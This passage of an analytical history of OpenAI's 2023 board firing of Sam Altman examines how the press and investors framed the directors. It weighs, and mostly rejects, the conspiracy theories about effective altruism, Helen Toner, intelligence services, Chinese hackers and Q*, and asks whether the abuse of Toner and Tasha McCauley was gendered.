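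The word "coup" is harder to trace. Employees were using it on the day of the firing. Altman and Brockman reportedly spoke of an "evil coup" in calls, but nobody has published the times of those calls. Either group may have picked up the word from the other, or both may have chosen it independently because it was the obvious term.

The word "coup" was soon in general use. Fortune put "boardroom coup" in quotation marks in the title of a video published on Monday, about three days after the firing. By 2026 the word was no longer associated only with Altman's supporters. In a mostly unflattering conversation about Altman on the New Yorker's radio programme, the host, David Remnick, calls the firing "the coup attempt", and Farrow repeats the phrase.

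Neither history includes figures for how many people saw each version. Both show that harsh descriptions of the board moved from private conversations into the press within three days, and that reporters could pick them up without a secret briefing because the letter was public and the staff were eager to talk.

### Reporters and investors

Journalists could quote only the people who would speak to them, and Altman's side spoke much more. Nadella used an interview with Kara Swisher to calm Microsoft's customers, who wanted to know what would happen if OpenAI disappeared. He told her that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". He later testified that "below" meant computing power, "around" meant the software interface customers used to reach OpenAI's models, and "above" meant Microsoft's own products. Field and Lopatto report that he also said "the drama of what was going on"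 had until then been drowning out what customers cared about.

That was reasonable for the head of a company with billions of dollars at stake, and Nadella's remark was not an attack on the directors. Zilis nevertheless found it "terrifying", because it suggested that Microsoft had the control over OpenAI that the nonprofit structure was supposed to prevent. The argument was also unequal, because Nadella could reach a large audience through a well-known journalist whenever he wanted, while the directors had decided to say almost nothing.

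Microsoft was also preparing its own explanation of the firing. At 7:31 a.m. on Sunday 19 November, Scott emailed Frank Shaw, the company's head of communications, copying in Nadella and other executives, to offer "our best understanding of what was going on". The email opens by describing Sutskever as a board member who had been "increasingly at odds with his boss" (trial record, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails, 2026, *The fate of civilization is at stake*).

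Scott was right that Sutskever was central to the firing, which many people online did not yet realise. But calling Altman "his boss" makes the firing sound like a workplace quarrel, when Sutskever was also one of the directors Altman answered to. Scott presumably expected Shaw to use this account with the press. It is a colleague's interpretation of events rather than a smear, and the email alone doesn't show whether any reporter heard it.

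Some investors criticised the directors under their own names. Vinod Khosla, an early backer of OpenAI, wrote that the board members' "religion of 'effective altruism'" and its misapplication could have delayed the benefits of AI. Robison quoted this in her December Fortune article on Toner and explained it as a reference to Toner's ties to the movement, which presented Khosla's criticism of the whole board as a remark about Toner. Robison had some grounds for this, since Toner's connections to effective altruism were well documented, but Sutskever and D'Angelo had also voted for the firing.

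Geoff Lewis's suggestion on CNBC that Toner served a foreign power was more damaging, and it spread in a similar way. Business Insider published an article about it the next day. The headline responsibly stated that he had no evidence, but the article still brought the claim to people who had not been watching CNBC. Reporters cannot correct a prominent investor's baseless accusation without also spreading it.

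Investors also had a financial interest in how the public saw the firing. The more unreasonable the directors looked, the safer Altman's position and the value of the investors' shares were. This is a good reason to treat the investors' descriptions of the board with caution, though someone who has put millions of dollars into a company may sincerely think that the people who nearly broke it acted foolishly.

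### Whether anyone organised the abuse

There is some case for blaming Altman's campaign. Powerful people who wanted the directors gone were in constant contact and described the board harshly to employees, investors and reporters, and hostility towards the directors grew at the same time. If Altman and Brockman were calling the firing an "evil coup", they were making a moral accusation against four identifiable people, and they could have guessed that some listeners would escalate it.

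But the theories on X began on Friday, as soon as the board published its announcement, before the campaign to reinstate Altman had a letter, a slogan or an offer from Microsoft. Some of the harshest early critics were on the Effective Altruism Forum and were very unlikely to be taking instructions from Altman. They were angry because the board had done something drastic without explaining it.

The attacks also continued after the campaign to reinstate Altman had succeeded. Lewis went on television about a week after OpenAI announced the deal for Altman's return. That deal already provided for Toner to leave the board, so nobody needed to pressure her into resigning. Lewis may have wanted to discredit her in case the argument over Altman started again, or he may have believed what he was suggesting.

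Musk's lawsuit gives another reason to doubt that Altman asked anyone to go after Toner or McCauley online. Musk's lawyers had a strong interest in making Altman look bad, and they obtained private messages from the weekend of the firing. A text containing such a request would have helped them, but The Verge's reports on the exhibits don't mention one. This is only moderate evidence that he made no such request, since people make sensitive requests by phone, and the lawyers were choosing exhibits for a case about a charity's assets, not online abuse.

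Farrow's account of attacks on Altman himself offers stronger evidence of an organised smear. While reporting their article, he and Marantz heard damaging claims about Altman's private life from many people in the industry, investigated them for months and found nothing to support them. Farrow says Altman's rivals were pushing these claims, and that he and Marantz have dossiers from intermediaries of Musk, some of whom Musk had paid. No comparable dossier on any of the four directors has become public.

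The board's silence, the threat to the share sale and the near-collapse of a company that hundreds of people cared about are enough to explain most of the anger. The campaign for Altman's return probably made it worse by giving angry people words to use and the sense that everyone who mattered agreed with them. People in this industry are evidently capable of organising a smear, so that possibility shouldn't be ruled out, but nobody has traced a particular abusive post about a director to a request from Altman, Microsoft or an investor.

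## The theories about the directors' hidden motives

The directors gave only one vague reason for firing Sam Altman, so other people proposed their own. The most common theory was that effective altruists had staged a coup to slow AI down. The theory grew out of two directors' real ties to the movement, and part of it is defensible. Others suggested that Helen Toner worked for the Chinese Communist Party, that intelligence services were behind the firing, that Altman had bought data from Chinese hackers, or that OpenAI's researchers had discovered something frightening called Q*. There is no good evidence that any of these four explains the firing.

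### The charge of an effective altruist coup

Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, was one of the first prominent people to make the charge. Without claiming to know the board's motives, he wrote that if this was "really some EA, decel, AI safety coup", the board had "torched $80B of value" and investors would sue it. Roberts (2023), in *OpenAI’s crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, quoted him on the morning of Monday 20 November. Roberts thought it was hard to tell how much effective altruism had contributed, though he expected the affair to make the movement even less popular.

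Vinod Khosla, who was less cautious, made his remark about the directors' "religion" in an opinion article for The Information. Slashdot posted about it in *OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of AI*, which drew 80 comments. In the sentence before the remark, Khosla complained that "fancy titles" can give people a false sense of understanding innovation, and he used Toner's job title at Georgetown as his example, so Robison was right to connect the remark with her. Khosla also argued that the best companies are led by their founders, who risk everything. By that standard, he should also have taken Sutskever, another OpenAI founder, seriously.

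Farrow and Marantz's New Yorker article reports that Chris Lehane, a crisis-communications specialist who was helping Altman the weekend of his firing, has insisted that rogue effective altruists orchestrated a coup. It also reports that Reid Hoffman told Satya Nadella the firing might be due to "effective-altruism craziness".

Hoffman was guessing, though his opinion deserves more weight than most because he had been on OpenAI's board until March 2023. He told Farrow and Marantz that he had not known what was going on, and had looked for embezzlement or sexual harassment and found nothing. The directors had kept Sutskever's memo secret, so ideology was a natural next guess. Hoffman was also an investor in OpenAI and a director of Microsoft.

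Some journalists soon presented the guess as fact. On 22 November, Axios' *How OpenAI is testing tech’s shibboleths* (2023) attributed "longtermist" effective altruism, which gives great weight to the distant future, to much of the board that fired Altman. The Daily Beast's *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI’s Sam Altman Firing Fiasco* blamed "a reactionary ideology" that each member of the "coup" seemed to share to some degree. Orlowski's *Sam Altman and the cult of effective altruism* (2023), in the British magazine Spiked, claimed that the board "consists of EA enthusiasts" and could fire the chief executive if OpenAI strayed from the movement's principles. The second claim was wrong, because the directors' duty was to OpenAI's mission and Charter, which Altman and his co-founders had also adopted.

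According to The Daily Beast, an OpenAI spokesman had told the technology site VentureBeat that "none of our board members are effective altruists". This denial isn't strong evidence either, because Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud had given companies a reason to distance themselves from the movement. Toner and McCauley could also have had ties to effective altruism without calling themselves effective altruists.

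### The evidence for the charge

Toner and McCauley had both worked in the effective altruism movement, Platformer reported during the crisis. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from two years later, OpenAI lawyer Sarah Eddy asks Sutskever about a series of relationships linking Toner to Anthropic, a rival AI company. Toner had been associated with Open Philanthropy, which was associated with Holden Karnofsky. He is married to Daniela Amodei, who works at Anthropic with her brother Dario. The siblings founded the company with other former OpenAI employees.

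Eddy was presumably suggesting that Toner was close to a competitor. The relationships are real, although Sutskever had only "vague knowledge" of the first. They are some reason to ask whether anyone influenced Toner's vote, but they don't show that anyone did. Karnofsky had also been a director of OpenAI, so many people at the company could be connected to Anthropic in the same way.

The paper Toner co-wrote in October 2023 is better evidence, because it records what she thought a few weeks before the vote. Its main subject is "costly signals", which CSET, the Georgetown think tank where she worked, defines as statements or actions that leave the sender worse off if they don't keep their word. For example, a company that publicly promises to test its models before release would damage its reputation by breaking the promise, so outsiders have more reason to believe it.

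Toner and her co-authors described four ways a government or company can make a signal costly. It can commit itself in public, which they call tying hands, spend money up front that it won't get back, accept a cost due later, or pay a cost now that it may recover depending on what it does. They applied these ideas to military AI, governments' promises about democratic values, and companies that release language models. Their advice was mainly for policymakers, who might, for example, include such signals in exercises and talks with rival countries.

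The passage that caused trouble was about Anthropic, which had held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released a product of similar ability. The paper treated this delay as a costly signal and praised Anthropic for avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur". Sutskever remembered little about the paper's criticism of OpenAI, but did remember that it praised Anthropic. He called it "a strange thing for her to do".

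It is fair to conclude from the paper that Toner thought OpenAI's release of ChatGPT had encouraged others to be careless, and that she admired a competitor's restraint. Someone with these views might well want OpenAI to slow down. But the paper contains no plan to remove Altman, and a person can want a company to be more careful without wanting to sack its chief executive.

Altman's reaction to the paper may have mattered more than its contents. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that McCauley testified in 2026 that Altman had lied to another director about whether she intended to remove Toner over the paper. According to The Mendocino Voice, Altman told the court that he disagreed with the two women's accounts of his honesty but was not aware of what they had said. If McCauley's account is right, the paper helped cause the firing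 because of how Altman used it against Toner.

Toner's remark that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission also supports the charge, since many people would find it alarming in a director. But she made it after the firing, in reply to executives who wanted Altman back. Robison quotes her as saying that the goal of firing him was "to strengthen OpenAI and make it more able to achieve its mission".

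WilmerHale's findings support her on this. In the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the law firm found that the directors had expected the firing to ease internal management problems and had not anticipated that it would destabilise the company. If so, they showed poor foresight, but they can't have been trying to wreck OpenAI.

### The evidence against it

Removing Altman took four votes, and only Toner and McCauley had well-documented ties to effective altruism. Anyone who thinks the movement staged a coup therefore has to explain why Sutskever and D'Angelo also voted to remove him.

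Sutskever's role seems especially hard to reconcile with the theory that two effective altruists recruited him. Robertson and colleagues reported from the courtroom that, according to Toner's testimony, the process started when Sutskever contacted her with serious concerns about Altman. Before that, he had not often dealt with her or McCauley in 2023, according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. When he sent the independent directors his memo, he already thought the right response was "termination". D'Angelo had probably asked him for the screenshots.

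A defender of the charge could reply that Sutskever shared the movement's fears without belonging to it. Roberts repeats a story from The Atlantic that Sutskever commissioned and burned a wooden effigy of an AI that did not meet its makers' objectives. According to Farrow and Marantz, he told another director that he didn't think Altman was the person who should have "his finger on the button". So his fears about AI probably affected his vote.

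Worrying about dangerous AI doesn't make someone an effective altruist. Altman wrote in 2015 that a superhuman machine might wipe out humanity simply because it didn't care about people. Directors who shared that worry were doing what OpenAI's founders had asked a board to do.

Two people who had no part in the vote also complained about how Altman treated the board or his colleagues, and neither complaint concerned effective altruism. Shivon Zilis testified that the "entire board" had expressed extreme concern when OpenAI released ChatGPT without telling them. Mira Murati testified that Altman had undermined her and set executives against each other. Zilis is not an ideal witness, because she has close ties to Elon Musk, who was suing Altman. Murati is a better one, because she had wanted Altman back.

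The directors' own explanations were mainly about trust. McCauley described "buckets of concerns", which The Mendocino Voice lists as Altman's resistance to oversight, his lies, and worries that senior leaders had raised. Toner denied that the directors had wanted to slow OpenAI's work. Even Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told employees the morning after Altman was fired that the decision was not about the company's safety practices, according to Fortune (2023).

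WilmerHale likewise found that the decision to remove Altman came from a loss of trust between him and the board. It found that the decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security" or the pace of development. It also concluded that the directors' public statement of 17 November had accurately given their reasons.

The public has only OpenAI's summary of these findings, and OpenAI had an interest in announcing that its products were not the problem. But the finding on motive also cleared the former directors of an accusation by Altman's own advisers, and OpenAI had no obvious reason to help them. Toner agrees with OpenAI about the motive, though the two sides agree on little else about the firing.

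The directors also had little reason to hide a safety motive. OpenAI's Charter would have allowed them to act on one, and stating it publicly might have won them support from people who feared AI. Some of their harshest early critics were effective altruists, who would presumably have been gentler if they had thought their own movement was behind the firing.

Concern about safety may still have played a part. One of the lies the directors alleged was about whether a new model needed a safety review, and a director who thinks AI could be catastrophic will take such a lie more seriously than one who sees it as ordinary software. McCauley told the court that it was "very suboptimal" for one chief executive to make decisions of this kind when the public good was at stake. Altman may have had something like this in mind when he told the jury he had "doubts" that his candour was "the full reason"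 for his removal, as quoted in Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026). As a defendant whose honesty was under attack, he had a motive to say this, but his doubt is not unreasonable.

Effective altruism probably influenced how much importance Toner and McCauley attached to Altman's behaviour, and it may have made them more willing to risk the company's value. There is no good evidence for the claim that the movement organised the firing.

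Some writers went further and looked for a person behind the directors. *Disaster Altruism and the Weekend Revolution at OpenAI*, a newsletter essay, concedes that labels such as "decel" and "effective altruist" don't fit every director, but it also points readers to "one speculation" about several directors' links to Dustin Moskovitz and his supposed battle with Altman. Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, is the main funder of Open Philanthropy. A donor that large will have links to a large share of the people who work on AI risk, so the links alone are very weak evidence that he had anything to do with the vote.

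### The claim that Toner might be a Chinese agent

On 27 November, the host of CNBC's *Squawk Box* asked Geoff Lewis, the founder of the investment firm Bedrock Capital, what might have led to Altman's removal. Lewis first called it "a classic human power struggle. Nothing more, nothing less". He then said that people should be asking about Toner's background. She seemed "like a lovely human being", he said, but "was she a CCP agent? I'd like to know the answer to that question."

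Business Insider reported that Lewis gave no evidence, and it found no clear indication that Toner had ties to the Chinese Communist Party. Nothing that has come out since supports the claim.

Toner did live briefly in Beijing, where she studied China's AI industry as a research affiliate of Oxford University's Center for the Governance of AI. Researchers who specialise in a country often spend time there, but Lewis treated her stay as grounds for suspecting her of serving the Chinese government.

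Toner's published views don't fit the accusation well. In a 2023 essay in the magazine Foreign Affairs, she argued that China's AI developers depended "a great deal" on Western innovations and that the country did "not appear poised to surge ahead" of the United States. She was answering people who opposed regulating American AI for fear that China would overtake it.

The essay doesn't prove Toner innocent, because a Chinese agent might also want Americans to regulate their companies and feel relaxed about China. But if both praise for Chinese AI and doubts about it count against her, nothing she could write would help. The accuser therefore needs to supply the evidence.

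Lewis may have been sincere. He had warned in 2019 that China might be using TikTok to take over American social media, and in a 2022 interview about his investment in a defence contractor he implied that China might destroy the United States. But he was also an investor in OpenAI, and Toner had just tried to remove its chief executive. He phrased the accusation as a question, so he could raise it on national television without claiming it was true. This did about as much damage to Toner as a direct claim would have, since viewers could not check the answer and she could not disprove the accusation.

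There are no good figures for how many people repeated the claim. Toner's employer evidently did not believe it, since she was interim executive director of the Georgetown centre by September 2025. In an interview that month, she discussed how China exaggerates its chip production and whether it matters that China could steal advanced AI models trained in the United States.

### The theory about intelligence services

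*The national security dimension of OpenAI's leadership struggle*, a forum post from about the time of Altman's return, suggested that Toner was close to a different intelligence community. The author noted that she had a master's degree in security studies from Georgetown, which has a reputation for sending graduates into government and intelligence work. The author also claimed that McCauley had "national security ties" because her husband, an actor, had played the whistleblower Edward Snowden in a film.

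From this, the author argued that the US government would never let a company like OpenAI operate without some national-security oversight, and that one way to provide it was to place people on the board. The author suggested that progress on OpenAI's next model, GPT-5, might have "set off alarm bells" and led someone to decide to supervise the company more closely.

It is reasonable to think that intelligence agencies take an interest in powerful AI, but that interest is not evidence that they placed people on the board or influenced the vote. The author admitted that Toner's degree did not mean she was in the CIA. McCauley's marriage to an actor who had played a man famous for exposing the National Security Agency (NSA) would, if anything, suggest sympathy for the agency's critics. The author avoided this problem by describing the two directors as close to the intelligence community "and/or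 its critics", which covers nearly anyone interested in the subject.

One reader replied that the McCauley connection was "far-fetched, to say the least". Another defended it, adding that the founder of McCauley's former company had once run research for the Israeli air force and that her husband's grandfather had been on Hollywood's anti-communist blacklist. Someone also called McCauley the "X-factor" because of her low profile. That seems to have encouraged people to search her family and career for clues, although being private doesn't necessarily mean she was hiding anything.

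A week later, the author added a note to the post accepting the criticism that this was "pure speculation on my part". Few people who spread theories about the firing have been as honest. There is no sign that this theory reached a large audience. Later testimony points to a much more ordinary process, in which Sutskever gathered complaints from inside the company and took them to directors who already had doubts.

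### The secret deal with Chinese hackers

The strangest theory was about Altman and appeared on Blind, a site where technology workers post anonymously. Covucci reproduced it in the Daily Dot article *Did a secret deal with Chinese hackers unearthed by the NSA*. The poster's claim to have the story "third hand direct from the source" is contradictory.

According to the poster, OpenAI had run short of data for training its models and had bought more from a Chinese hacking group called Double Dragon, using a shell company in Singapore to hide the contract. In this account, China found out and told President Biden, who had the NSA investigate. The NSA supposedly confirmed the deal, and OpenAI's board fired Altman after learning of it.

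The only checkable part of this theory was the board's statement that Altman had not been "consistently candid". The poster took that to refer to the secret contract, but it could refer to almost any secret. It is also unclear why China would tell the US president about its own hackers' business.

The story then moved to TikTok, where one video about it passed 150,000 views. When someone asked for evidence, the account that posted the video replied "trust me, bro" and predicted that the truth would come out within a few weeks. No evidence has appeared since. WilmerHale's findings also contradict the story, because the firm found that the decision did not arise from security concerns, and a secret purchase of stolen data would surely have been one.

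This theory was unfair to Altman, whom it accused of a serious crime. It portrayed the directors rather favorably, as people who had discovered illegal conduct and acted on it. It also reached a large audience compared with the other surviving examples, though a smaller one than Stevenson's post about D'Angelo. A history that included only the baseless claims about Toner and McCauley would give the false impression that all online speculation favored Altman.

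### Q*

Q*, pronounced "Q-star", was a real research project. On 23 November, two days after OpenAI announced the deal for Altman's return, Reuters reported in *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) that several researchers had written to the board before the firing to warn of a discovery that could threaten humanity. Reuters had not seen the letter and relied on two unnamed sources, who described it as one of several reasons for the firing.

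After Reuters contacted OpenAI, the company acknowledged the Q* project in a message to staff. Q* could reportedly solve basic mathematical problems, which some employees took as a sign of progress towards artificial general intelligence. The story was attractive because it seemed to explain why the board had acted so suddenly and said so little.

That night the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen asked on X, "Seriously though — what did Ilya see?" Musk replied that something had "scared Ilya enough to want to fire Sam". Mollman (2023), in *Elon Musk warns ‘something scared’ OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever*, noted that Andreessen had ridiculed people who fear AI, so curiosity about a hidden discovery was not limited to the board's sympathisers. Musk, by contrast, had long warned about AI and now had a competing company. The previous weekend he had answered "Exactly" when someone suggested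 that there was a "bombshell variable" the public didn't know about.

Platformer soon contradicted the claim about the letter, reporting that the board had never received one about Q*. International Business Times' *OpenAI Board Didn't Receive A Letter About Q* reports that a source told The Verge the same thing and added that the company's research progress had played no role in the firing. An OpenAI spokesperson also denied that researchers' concerns had prompted the board to act.

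At first, anonymous sources contradicted each other, and a company spokesperson supported one side. Sworn testimony has since made the denials much more convincing. Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year, so he did not need a sudden discovery to alarm him. His deposition suggests that what he saw was mostly screenshots from Murati of disagreements among OpenAI's executives. Some researchers may still have been worried about Q* and told colleagues so, but the claim that this caused the firing is unsupported.

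Musk also posted a link to a different letter, supposedly from OpenAI staff, which accused Altman and Greg Brockman of "a disturbing pattern of deceit and manipulation". He commented that these seemed like "concerns worth investigating". The letter had appeared briefly on GitHub, a site for sharing computer code, and gave few specifics. Platformer found that the board had never received this one either. The letter's wording resembles Sutskever's memo, but that doesn't prove it genuine, because the board had already publicly accused Altman of a lack of candour and anyone could have expanded on that accusation.

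Altman was the target of this second letter, and the Q* story was mostly unflattering to him too, since it implied that he was pursuing work his own researchers thought dangerous. The story made the directors look responsible to people who took the danger seriously. Skeptics would have thought the board had panicked over a program that could do school mathematics, and taken this as further proof of an effective altruist coup.

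### Why the first charge is different

A conspiracy theory here means a claim, held without adequate evidence, that hidden actors caused an event. The modest version of the effective altruism charge doesn't involve hidden actors. The directors who voted are known, Toner's and McCauley's ties to the movement were public, and the dispute is about how much their beliefs affected their judgement. People can argue about this using Toner's paper, the directors' testimony and WilmerHale's findings, and they can change their minds. Motives are usually mixed, so people who have read all of this evidence may still reasonably disagree.

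The claims about Chinese agents, intelligence services and hackers all depend on a secret party that nobody has shown to be involved. Their proponents took an innocent or ambiguous fact, such as a stay in Beijing or a phrase in a press release, and treated the lack of further information as a sign of concealment.

The Q* story is harder to classify. Reuters published an ordinary news report that was probably wrong about the letter's role, and other journalists tested it within days. But the belief that a secret breakthrough caused the firing and that everyone involved has covered it up since is a conspiracy theory, because its believers have to treat every denial and three directors' testimony as part of the cover-up.

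The effective altruism charge can also become a conspiracy theory. If Lehane means that people outside the board planned the firing on the movement's behalf, he would need evidence that they did. Khosla's version required less evidence. He called the directors' beliefs a religion and said they had misapplied them, which is harsh and partly mistaken but is still criticism of how they used their power. Lewis's unsupported suggestion that a named woman might be a foreign agent is abuse.

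## Whether the abuse was gendered

Most of the abuse with a known author was about Toner, one of two women on the board. Abuse can be gendered because it targets a person's sex, as a sexual insult does, or because it is worse for women than for men who did the same thing. Very few of the surviving attacks on the directors mention sex. People seem to have attacked Toner more personally than the two men who voted with her, but she differed from them in other ways that could explain this, and nobody has compared the posts.

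### Sex as the content of the attacks

The closest thing to an openly sexist attack is probably the Pirate Wires article that called Toner crazy and the "decel queen of darkness". "Queen" refers to her sex, but a writer could just as easily have called D'Angelo a king of darkness, so the word alone is weak evidence of contempt for women. People have long called women crazy to avoid answering them, but they call men crazy too, and Fortune's remark about Sutskever's "cult-like behavior" was a similar jibe.

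No known post about the firing threatens either woman with sexual violence, insults her sexually or argues that women are unfit to run technology companies. Vinod Khosla mocked Toner's job title and the directors' beliefs, not their sex. An anonymous 2024 post on X with about 200,000 views accused Toner of "outright lying". Its arguments, which Marcus goes through in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, were about the release of ChatGPT, Altman's finances and the board's mission.

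Toner made her X account private at the height of the crisis, according to Kanebridge News' *The OpenAI Board Member Who Clashed With Sam Altman Shares Her Side*, a republished version of her Wall Street Journal interview. She was presumably getting a lot of unwelcome attention, but the article doesn't give her reason, and anger about the firing would have been enough to explain it without any gendered abuse.

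Sexism can also be hard to see in a single post. Someone who decides a woman is unqualified may believe he is objecting only to her CV. That kind of bias would show up only in how differently people treated women and men with similar records.

### How the press described the two women

CNBC's *Sam Altman's back. Here's who's on the new OpenAI board* introduced McCauley through her work at the Rand Corporation, a research institute, and GeoSim Systems, a company that models cities. It also noted that she is married to the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt. Mentioning her marriage is harmless in a short biography, and a biography of a man married to a film star would probably mention it too.

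The attention to McCauley's marriage became less harmless when people used her husband's role in a film about Edward Snowden as evidence that she had "national security ties." No known theory about Sutskever or D'Angelo relied on a partner's career, so this is the best example of people judging one of the women in a way they did not judge the men.

The focus on McCauley's husband also fits a wider pattern. *Feminist voices, partisan networks* (2026), a paper on how members of the European Parliament use social media, cites earlier research showing that people judge women politicians more often by their appearance, clothing or private life than by their opinions and decisions. But McCauley had a very low public profile, so anyone looking for something to write about her would soon have come across her husband.

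The personal detail reported about Toner was her age. Kanebridge News calls her "a relatively unknown 31-year-old academic from Australia", and Robison used almost the same words. Neither article gives the ages of Altman, D'Angelo or Sutskever, who were all in their thirties too. A reader could easily conclude that a very young woman had sacked an experienced man, although Altman was only about seven years older.

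However, both articles were mainly about Toner, and journalists often give the age of people they profile. Fortune also gave the age of Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who was 66 when she joined the board in 2024. Even Women's Agenda's *OpenAI's refreshed board of Silicon Valley men needs women fast*, an Australian article sympathetic to Toner, mentioned that she was "still in her thirties". Mentioning her age is not abuse, though it may have helped people who wanted to call her an amateur.

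By contrast, *Sam Altman is back at OpenAI. Where are the women?* (Adamczyk and Abrams, 2023) identified Toner and McCauley by their jobs and mentioned neither Toner's age nor McCauley's husband.

### The four directors compared

All four directors cast the same vote, so differences in how people treated them could be a sign of sexism.

| Director | Public profile before the firing | Main criticism and abuse | Outcome |
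|---|---|---|---|
| Helen Toner | Little known outside AI policy | Unqualified; an effective altruist who wanted to slow AI down; "crazy"; possibly a foreign agent (no evidence) | Lost her seat |
| Tasha McCauley | Little known | An effective altruist; suspicious because of her husband's film role (no good evidence) | Lost her seat |
| Ilya Sutskever | Famous AI researcher | Leader of a coup; "cult-like"; later, a man whom others had manipulated | Lost his seat but kept his job at the time |
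| Adam D'Angelo | Well known in the technology industry | Acted to protect his own product, Poe | Kept his seat |

The attacks on D'Angelo were about a real business interest. Those on Toner were more often personal, and the worst questioned her loyalty. Sutskever was born in the Soviet Union and spent much of his childhood in Israel, but no investor seems to have gone on television to ask whether he was a foreign agent. That might be because he is a man, because he had co-founded the company, or because Toner had lived in Beijing and many Americans worry more about China.

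Sutskever did get a lot of the blame. Tech.co's *New OpenAI Board Confirmed by Sam Altman with One Big Surprise* said he had "played the biggest part in briefly overthrowing Altman". Tangermann, in *There Are Now Zero Women on OpenAI's Board*, called the firing a coup "reportedly spearheaded by the eccentric Sutskever". People became kinder to him after he publicly regretted the firing and signed the staff letter. Neither woman did anything similar, so the kinder treatment he received is not good evidence of sexism. D'Angelo did not recant either, and he remained a target of the theory about Poe.

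Six months later, Toner was the director most publicly associated with the decision. Fortune (2024) called her "one of the ringleaders" of the attempt to overthrow Altman, though it also called all four directors "plotters". By then she had given a long interview about the firing and the others had said much less, so she was the obvious person to write about.

Toner had also been in a dispute with Altman before the vote, and newspapers reported this within days. In an email reported by the New York Times and summarised by Futurism, Altman complained about the damage her October paper had done and wrote that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight". According to Kanebridge News, Altman approached other directors and tried to convince each of them to remove her. Before his reinstatement he offered to apologise for how he had treated her over the paper, but he returned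 without apologising. Anyone following the story therefore had good reason, unrelated to her sex, to see Toner as his main opponent.

McCauley was also a woman, cast the same vote as Toner and had similar ties to effective altruism, yet there are far fewer known attacks on her. If people had mainly been reacting to women who opposed Altman, McCauley should have received more of the hostility. Toner's paper, her dispute with Altman and her remark about destroying the company explain the gap better. Still, some sexist abuse may be aimed at whichever woman people have heard of.

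It is hard to blame sexism mainly because the two women among the four directors were also the two with well-documented ties to effective altruism. Kanebridge News reports that some of Altman's backers, including Khosla, publicly derided Toner and McCauley in particular. The backers may have singled them out as women, as effective altruists or as both, and comparing the four directors can't show which.

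### Who kept a seat

The deal for Altman's return removed both women and one of the two men from the board. Women's Agenda wrongly reported that only the two women had left. Emily Bell, a founding director of the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, complained on X that OpenAI had fired the women while the "board chair" who oversaw the mess stayed. D'Angelo stayed, but Greg Brockman had been the chairman until the firing.

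The pattern is much weaker when Sutskever is included. If the one director who kept a seat had been chosen at random, there would have been a 50% chance of choosing a man, and therefore of both women losing their seats.

There were also practical reasons to keep D'Angelo. Gizmodo's *Altman Returns to OpenAI. The Board?* said he stayed "to maintain some continuity", which makes sense when every other independent director was leaving. Altman's texts to Murati show that he and Nadella were negotiating with D'Angelo that weekend, so both sides had already dealt with him. They may have found it easier to deal with a man who ran a technology company, but the known messages don't show this. At the end of November, VentureBeat wrote that it was still unclear why Toner and McCauley had left and D'Angelo had not.

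The choice of the two new directors is a separate matter from the abuse. Microsoft's Kevin Scott had firmly rejected one woman, Diane Greene, but a more obvious reason than her sex is that she had worked at Google's cloud business, a direct competitor of Microsoft's. The new board consisted of three white men: D'Angelo, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers.

### The reaction to the all-male board

Many people who were glad to see Altman back disliked that the new board was all men. Ashley Mayer, who runs a venture capital firm, wrote that she was thrilled for OpenAI's employees but found it "very 2023" for the happy ending to be "three white men on a board". Kara Swisher, who had spent days calling the old board a disaster, wrote, "Now let's add some women pls," according to VentureBeat. Evidently, people could think Toner and McCauley had done a bad job and still want women to replace them.

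Summers's appointment made the matter worse because, as president of Harvard nearly 20 years earlier, he had seemed to suggest that innate differences between the sexes were holding women back in science and engineering. He later apologised. Thorbecke reports in *OpenAI's technology is upending our everyday lives* that two members of Congress, Emanuel Cleaver and Barbara Lee, wrote to Altman and the board in December 2023 urging them to diversify quickly. Taylor replied to CNN that the three directors were "committed to forming a diverse board".

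The critics' main argument was about AI rather than fairness to the former directors. They argued that OpenAI says its technology should benefit all of humanity, but AI systems can reproduce the biases of the people who make them, and a board drawn from one narrow group may not notice. Fortune (2023) reported that experts on corporate boards listed the lack of diversity among the new board's main weaknesses. Elon Musk had different priorities, writing that the company needed directors who "deeply understand AI and will stand up to Sam". Toner, whom the deal had just removed, had a fair claim to both qualities.

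MacLellan (2023) reports in *Mozilla adds 4 new directors from diverse backgrounds to its nonprofit board* that several leading women in AI told the technology magazine WIRED they would not join OpenAI's new board if asked, because they feared being a token. MacLellan doesn't mention fear of online abuse as a reason. A woman who had watched the attacks on Toner might reasonably hesitate to join, but these interviews are not evidence that the attacks deterred any of the women.

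Margaret O'Mara, a historian at the University of Washington, attributed the board's make-up to a long-standing shortage of women. Tangermann quotes her telling WIRED that "there aren't enough women in the mix to begin with". Sasha Luccioni, an AI researcher at Hugging Face, told the magazine that AI was "not a very welcoming field for women". One dispute can remove every woman from a board that has only two, so on O'Mara's reading, nobody needed to be hostile to Toner and McCauley for OpenAI to end up with an all-male board.

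On 8 March 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced three new directors, all women. Sue Desmond-Hellmann had led the Gates Foundation, Nicole Seligman had been Sony's general counsel, and Fidji Simo ran the grocery-delivery company Instacart. Altman rejoined the board at the same time. Women now held three of the seven seats, compared with two of six before the firing. Fortune suggested the appointments could be a response to the earlier criticism.

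The appointments show that OpenAI was willing to have women on its board, but they are weak evidence about whether the abuse was gendered. None of the three women had voted to fire Altman, and all were senior executives with experience of large organisations, while Toner had spent her career on AI policy. People who objected to Toner because she was an effective altruist or a policy researcher, or because they wanted directors less likely to oppose Altman, would not have had the same reasons to object to the new directors.

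### Research on other women in public roles

Not all studies of online abuse find that women receive more of it than men. *Shooting the Messenger?* (2025) examined hateful replies to journalists and media outlets on social media and found no statistically significant difference between women and men in total harassment and hate. Insults and political hate depended more on a journalist's perceived politics than on their sex.

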